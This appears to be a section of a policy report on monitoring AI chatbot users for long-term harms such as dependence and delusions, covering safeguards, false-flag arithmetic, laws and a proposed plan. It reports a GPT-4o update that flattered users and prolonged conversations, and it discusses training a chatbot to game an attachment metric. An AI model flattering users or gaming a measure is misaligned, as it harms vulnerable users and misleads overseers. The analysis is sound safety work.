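Changes to a product can be more informative than counts of diagnoses. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, some users described grief, anger and a sense of loss, which Vasiliu compares to withdrawal. He infers that particular design features, more than AI companionship as such, raise the risk of compulsive use. The evidence is a qualitative study of posts on a Reddit forum, where the most upset users were probably the most likely to write. But the reaction followed the removal of an identifiable feature,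 and diagnosis counts don't isolate individual features.

Most of the facts behind a diagnosis are also outside a company's records:

| Feature of the disorder | What chat logs might contain | What they usually leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired control | A promise to stop, followed by a return the same night | Attempts to stop that the user never mentions |
| Rising priority | Longer or later sessions | What the user gave up to make time for them |
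| Continued use despite harm | Complaints about lost sleep or missed deadlines | Whether use of the chatbot caused them |
| Functional impairment | Occasional remarks about work or friends | Grades, performance at work and the views of friends |
| Persistence | Months of activity on one account | Conversations with other companies' chatbots |

A company could ask users directly, since a short questionnaire is inexpensive and would cover some of what the logs omit. But users would have to recognise the problem and be willing to report it. Most of the Swedish teenagers with a diagnosis scored below the cut-off on their own answers. Their clinic could also consult parents, interviews and medical records, while a chatbot company usually hears only from the user.

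## Monitoring in practice: company safeguards, legal duties and their costs

A chatbot company can look for signs of harm without waiting for a user to complain, although it can't interview her parents or see her grades. Companies and researchers have tried or proposed six kinds of monitoring, from a timer to a national system for reporting harm. They differ in how much they intrude on users and in which harms they could detect among those that emerge over many interactions. The evidence that they work is limited, and most of it concerns emergencies.

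### Monitoring that identifies nobody

By October 2025, OpenAI had added gentle break reminders to ChatGPT for people in long sessions, a safeguard that needs only a timer. According to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, safety researchers had suggested the idea several months earlier, after the company's study with MIT, but weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Some employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI didn't act on the suggestion until reports showed how badly some users had been affected.

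Reminders respond only to long sessions. Allan Brooks, who averaged about 14 hours a day with ChatGPT, would have seen about four a day if they had appeared every three hours. A student who chats for 20 minutes every evening would never see one, even though she would spend 30 hours with the chatbot over three months. Reminders are therefore better suited to the very long conversations in which false beliefs tend to develop than to gradual withdrawal from friends.

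OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on whether the reminders changed anyone's behaviour. The company could test this by showing them to a random half of the people who reach the time limit and comparing the two groups' use and sleep over the following weeks. Microsoft tried a stricter limit in 2023, when it temporarily capped the length of sessions with its Bing chatbot because, according to Morrin and co-authors, long conversations were more likely to depart from the intended tone. A cap forces a fresh start, which can help if the chatbot's own earlier replies are sustaining a delusion, but someone who is emotionally dependent can open another conversation.

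A company can also measure how often warning signs appear across many anonymised conversations, as Anthropic did with Claude. This method is best at detecting false beliefs, because people tend to state them. It detects dependence only when users mention it, and it rarely detects displacement or loss of skill. It can also show that a new version of a model behaves worse than the last, and the company can then withdraw the update without knowing who was affected.

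Classifier errors can greatly distort the measured rate of a rare event. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the true rate were 0.04% and false alarms made up the rest, a better classifier that removed them would cut the published rate by more than 40% without any improvement in users' mental health.

### Monitoring that follows a person

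Repeated surveys of consenting users can cover life outside the chat. They could detect dependence, displacement and some false beliefs, as well as loss of skill if they included a short test to complete without AI. Finding enough affected users is difficult. If 0.15% of users are affected, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 15 of them, and some of those won't reply. A company would have to invite a larger share of the users whose conversations contain warning signs, along with a random sample of everyone else to find cases the signs miss.

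Safety summaries, the notes that carry signs of danger from one ChatGPT conversation into another, are more intrusive because they are tied to an identified account and written without asking its owner any questions. OpenAI has a specially trained model write them. In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. It doesn't report the starting rates. If these are relative increases, a rise from 40% to 56% and a rise from 70% to 97% would both be improvements of about 39%, but the first would leave 44% of responses unsafe.

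Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a note affects later conversations, and the user may not know why the chatbot has become cautious. The notes seem to do little harm to other users' conversations, since people had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with the notes and without them.

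These results are good evidence that a model can use a summary of the history, which is what the threshold model requires of a history-dependent policy. But OpenAI's notes don't cover dependence, so the results are not evidence about it. A note about dependence might record that in week five the student found the chatbot easier to talk to than her friends. OpenAI deletes its notes after a limited time, but this one would have to be kept for months. It would also reveal more about her, and it could be out of date by the time the chatbot used it, since she might have made up with everyone.

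Staff review is even more intrusive, because a stranger reads what the user wrote. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes using automated detection, user reports and human review together. In principle, staff could detect any longitudinal harm that leaves traces in the text, including the student's withdrawal.

Reviewers have to know what to look for and have time to find it. When complaints about delusional conversations began to arrive in 2025, OpenAI's investigators weren't yet searching for self-harm or psychological distress, according to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the millions of messages it has to review. One reviewer, Sarah, felt that she read people's diaries for a living. Review after the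 event can help a company improve its rules, but it may do nothing for the person who wrote the messages.

A lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in April 2025, raises a related problem. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's systems found 377 messages in his conversations that met its definition of self-harm content. The figure comes from a legal dispute and deserves some caution. If it is right, OpenAI could detect the danger in individual messages but lacked an effective rule for accounts where such messages kept accumulating.

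### Reporting harm as doctors report side effects

The remaining instrument is adverse-event reporting, which starts with a harm and works back to its cause. When a patient has a bad reaction to a medicine, the doctor or patient can report it to a regulator, which looks for patterns across reports. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), by the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a student co-author, calls for a similar system for chatbots, with continuous monitoring and public reporting of all adverse effects. Its evidence comes from press reports, lawsuits and informal tests, and it acknowledges that nobody had monitored such harms systematically.

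Drug regulators can't calculate a risk from reports alone, because most reactions go unreported. Instead, they compare the share of one drug's reports that involve a particular reaction with the share for other drugs. The same comparison could be made for chatbots. If 40 of 200 reports about one chatbot concerned delusions (20%), compared with 50 of 1,000 reports about all the others (5%), the fourfold difference would justify an investigation. The cause might still be a newspaper article that prompted people to report delusions involving that chatbot.

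Morrin and co-authors propose a more informative version in which clinicians file brief reports of suspected cases, patients can donate their transcripts, and researchers link these to hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. The records would still need strict access controls. If researchers also knew how many people used each product, they could begin to estimate rates.

Incident reporting suits severe events that somebody connects with a chatbot, such as a psychotic episode or a suicide attempt, so it could find harms too rare for a trial of 2,000 people to detect. It would probably miss the student, who doesn't see a doctor and has no event to report. It also requires a channel for receiving reports, and Brooks did not find one when he wrote to OpenAI's support team.

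### When most flags are wrong

The same arithmetic applies to every instrument that singles out individual users. Suppose a service has a million weekly users and 0.15% of them are affected, which is OpenAI's estimate for heightened emotional attachment. Suppose also that a detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of affected users, and a specificity of 99%, meaning it correctly passes 99% of the others. These would be excellent results for a harm this hard to define.

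| | Affected | Not affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 12% of the flags are correct. The detector wrongly flags just 1% of unaffected people, but there are so many of them that these false flags outnumber the people who are affected. OpenAI compares this problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

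For every affected user it finds, the detector flags more than seven who are fine. An intervention is therefore worthwhile only if it helps an affected person at least seven times as much as it harms someone who was fine. A friendly question about the user's week or an invitation to fill in a short questionnaire would easily pass this test. Closing the account or contacting a relative or the police would require much stronger evidence, such as an explicit statement that the user is in immediate danger.

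Having staff check every flag would be expensive. At ten minutes each, 11,335 flags would take about 1,900 hours a week, or the full working time of 47 people. For 800 million users, the same rate of flags would require nearly 38,000 reviewers. Ten minutes also isn't long enough to read three months of conversations.

Raising the threshold for a flag would reduce false flags but miss more affected users. If specificity rose to 99.9% while sensitivity fell to 60%, the detector would find 900 affected users and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so nearly half of the flags would be right. It would miss 600 affected users, up from 150 at the lower threshold.

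Requiring a second flag a few weeks later makes sense for a harm that is supposed to last, but many of the detector's mistakes would repeat. A novelist writing a love story with the chatbot's help, for example, will look attached to it every week. If the mistakes were independent, a second flag would leave 1,215 affected users and only about 100 others, and 92% of the remaining flags would be right. If half of the 9,985 wrongly flagged users are like the novelist, about 5,040 of the 9,985 would remain, and only 19% of the flags would be right.

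Mistakes that don't recur for the same users affect more people over time. If the detector ran every week and its errors were completely independent, 41% of unaffected users would be falsely flagged at least once within a year. A company that stored flags permanently would wrongly record a large share of its users as emotionally dependent.

The reliability of a flag also depends on how common the harm is among a product's users. If 5% of a companion app's users were affected, the original detector would correctly flag 45,000 users per million and wrongly flag 9,500, so 83% of its flags would be right. The same flag could therefore justify a more direct intervention on a companion app such as Replika than on a general assistant that most people use for work.

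### What the laws regulate

Legislators have mostly chosen duties that don't require companies to identify who is being harmed.

| Law | Status | What the duty attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Responses about suicide and self-harm; session length for minors |
| New York's law on AI companions | In force since 5 November 2025 | Responses to users who express suicidal thoughts; session length |
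| China's measures on human-like AI services | Consultation draft of December 2025 | Session length, design and the user's condition |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force since 2 February 2025 | Manipulative techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm |

California's Senate Bill 243 applies to companion chatbots, which it defines partly by their ability to sustain a relationship across many interactions. Most of the duties it places on operators, however, don't address patterns across those interactions. An operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them, at least every three hours of continuous use, that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

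An early version of the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging more engagement. Legislators removed this requirement, which targeted a design suspected of causing dependence, before the bill passed. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That number measures the operator's activity rather than the users' condition, since it would rise if more users were in danger or if the detector became more sensitive.

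Article 47 of New York's General Business Law has a similar structure. Operators of AI companions must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. They must also remind all users, not only minors, that they aren't talking to a human. They must do this at the start of an interaction, though they need not do so more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The reminder need not suggest a break. It may make little difference to an adult who already knows the companion is a machine and is attached to it anyway.

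Neither three-hour rule adds up time across sessions. They resemble a workplace exposure rule that covers one long shift but sets no yearly limit.

The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published for consultation goes much further, though only the final measures can bind companies. Under the draft, services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally would have to remind users to pause after more than two hours of continuous use. Providers could not design these services to replace social contact or induce dependence. They would also have to assess users' emotions and how dependent they are, while protecting their privacy, and intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction.

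That last duty comes closest to a legal requirement for a history-dependent policy. It would also make every provider face the false-alarm problem, because the draft sets no standard of accuracy and does not define a necessary intervention. A provider that feared punishment for missing cases would have a reason to flag people even in doubtful cases.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they both materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate prohibition covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Recital 29, which helps to interpret the prohibitions, says that the harms include those that "may be accumulated over time"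 and that the provider need not have intended the harm.

A regulator could therefore consider a user's whole history with a chatbot without finding any single reply unlawful, but it would still have to prove that the chatbot used a prohibited technique. Begging users not to leave might count as one, but giving patient, truthful and sympathetic answers probably would not, even if the user became lonely. The hardest cases of longitudinal harm therefore probably fall outside the prohibition. Recitals also have no binding force of their own.

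American state attorneys general are testing a different approach in court, having sued OpenAI in 2026. Their allegations don't establish that the company's products harmed anyone. Plaintiffs who sue over a product's design, or over how a company described the product's safety, may not need to identify a single response that caused the harm. Evidence of harm over time could therefore matter more in court than under a rule about individual responses, if judges accept it.

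### Objections to monitoring

Monitoring someone's emotional state for months creates the kind of record people least want others to see. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents and real prompts to show that people already read ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models, and that some contain sensitive personal details. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that the EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting the data has the duty to inform users.

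A weekly score adds a privacy risk even though companies already hold the conversations. It turns a person's remarks about a bad week into a label of dependence, which an employer, insurer or court could use without reading the conversations. Companies could reduce this risk by collecting less. A counter that records the number of flagged weeks and expires after two months reveals much less than a transcript. The company could also forbid staff to use it for advertising or training.

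Cox's report about reviewers also weakens the suggestion that privacy alone prevents companies from protecting users. If a company lets people read sensitive conversations to improve its product, it can't easily argue that a limited, disclosed check for the user's benefit would be too intrusive. It must still disclose the check, because knowing about one kind of reading doesn't mean agreeing to the other.

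A contented heavy user may object that his habits are none of the company's business. Suppose the student's flatmate spends three hours a day with his Spanish-speaking character, enjoys it, and still sees his friends. If the app keeps asking whether he is all right, it treats a hobby as a symptom. Defining the harm by functional impairment instead of hours answers most of this objection, because he doesn't meet that definition. Someone who sees less of their friends and is happy with the trade-off could still object. An adult is entitled to make that choice, so a company should at most ask, offer help, and accept a refusal for a reasonable period. The case for going further is stronger for children and for people who have asked for a limit themselves.

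Intervening can also deprive people of useful support. Frances, a critic of the industry, accepts in Psychiatric Times that chatbots can be excellent supportive therapists for people with everyday stress or mild problems, but proposes screening instruments to help filter out those most vulnerable to a chatbot's flattery, including socially isolated people. Because so many flags are wrong, such a filter would exclude many people who would have benefited, and some of those it correctly excluded would have nobody else to talk to at the time.

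Morrin and co-authors also note that premature or imposed endings are common in psychotherapy and associated with worse outcomes. People often improve during a call to a crisis line, and an unplanned disconnection can interrupt that improvement. They stress that such research doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful. It is still a good reason to test whether a refusal or a cut-off is the safe option. They also warn that frequent interruptions may seem intrusive and drive people away, possibly to a product with no safeguards.

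The remaining objection is that companies will improve the measured number without improving the product. If a regulator judged OpenAI by the share of messages that express attachment, the company could train ChatGPT to change the subject whenever a user became affectionate. The rate would fall, but users might be as dependent as before. Ordinary training towards a target can produce this result without anyone acting dishonestly.

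In April 2025, OpenAI put performance metrics ahead of its own staff's sound judgement. Before the company released an update to GPT-4o, known internally as HH, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried it and thought it felt off. The update praised users excessively and did too much to prolong conversations. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics and released it anyway. According to Georgetown Law, the company withdrew the update four days later.

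One remedy is to judge success by something the chatbot can't influence directly, such as a questionnaire about friendships that an outside organisation sends to a random sample of users. Outsiders should also test the safeguards, because a company's own list of features doesn't show whether they work. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that tests by the family advocacy group Common Sense Media found that guardrails OpenAI had promised for teenagers weren't working as described.

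### A monitoring plan for emotional dependence

A company could combine several of these instruments in a plan that allows for their errors. The following example covers adults who use a general chatbot. Its accuracy figures are assumptions that the company would have to replace with measurements.

A user is emotionally dependent if they feel a need for the chatbot, are distressed when it is unavailable, and have either tried and failed to cut down or suffered damage to their work, studies or relationships. The pattern must last at least four weeks, rather than the 12 months usual for gaming disorder, because the purpose is to offer help early and not to diagnose. Time spent with the chatbot isn't part of the definition.

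**Measure.** Once a week, a classifier checks each account for signs of attachment, such as the user saying that the chatbot is easier to talk to than friends. The company stores only whether the account was flagged, and deletes that record after eight weeks. It tells users about the check and lets them turn it off. An outside organisation runs a short questionnaire based on the definition, and shares individual answers with the company only if the user agrees.

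The company invites a user to complete the questionnaire after two flags at least four weeks apart. This example uses the earlier figures, in which half of the false flags repeat, and assumes that affected users remain affected throughout. Out of a million users, the company invites 1,215 who are affected and about 5,040 who are not. The example also assumes that 40% of each group reply and that the questionnaire has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

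| Stage | Affected | Not affected | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 0.15% |
| One flag | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Two flags | 1,215 | 5,040 | 19% |
| Replied to the questionnaire | 486 | 2,016 | 19% |
| Met the definition | 389 | 101 | 79% |

Almost four in five of the people remaining at the last stage are actually affected, but the plan has reached only about a quarter of the original 1,500. Most of the rest were missed because they didn't reply to the questionnaire. Making it compulsory would reach more of them but would also make the plan much harder to defend.

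The company's action should match the strength of the evidence. After two flags, the chatbot mentions the invitation once, in a neutral tone, and continues to help as usual. It doesn't become colder without explanation. People who meet the definition can choose a less relationship-seeking version of the chatbot, stop notifications that invite them back, and set their own limits on use. The company also offers them information about other sources of support. It doesn't close accounts, contact relatives or pass transcripts to staff because of this process. It handles signs of immediate danger through a separate emergency procedure.

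Some evidence supports the less relationship-seeking version, since Kirk and colleagues found that colder chatbots produced less attachment within a month. Nobody knows whether switching to one helps a person who is already attached. Replika users' reactions when the app removed erotic role-play suggest that an imposed change could hurt, so the user should choose the switch and be able to reverse it.

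To check outcomes, the company offers the options immediately to a random half of the people who meet the definition and consent, and to the rest after 12 weeks. The outside organisation asks both groups about dependence, contact with friends, well-being, and use of other companies' chatbots. The last question matters because using one product less is not a success if the person has moved to another.

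If all 490 people agreed to take part, the trial could reliably detect a difference between the groups of about a quarter of a standard deviation. With ten million users instead of one million, it could detect a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The company should decide in advance which result would make it stop. For example, if people offered the options became less dependent but lonelier, the plan would have failed even though its main measure had improved.

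The outside organisation also sends the questionnaire to 20,000 randomly chosen users who don't have two flags. Under the assumptions above, only about six of them would be affected. If 200 were, the classifier would be missing around 10,000 people per million, most of whom, like the student, had never written anything that looked like attachment. The company couldn't identify them all, but it could compare answers between users it had randomly assigned to different versions of the chatbot. If one version left fewer people dependent, the company could make it the default for everyone.
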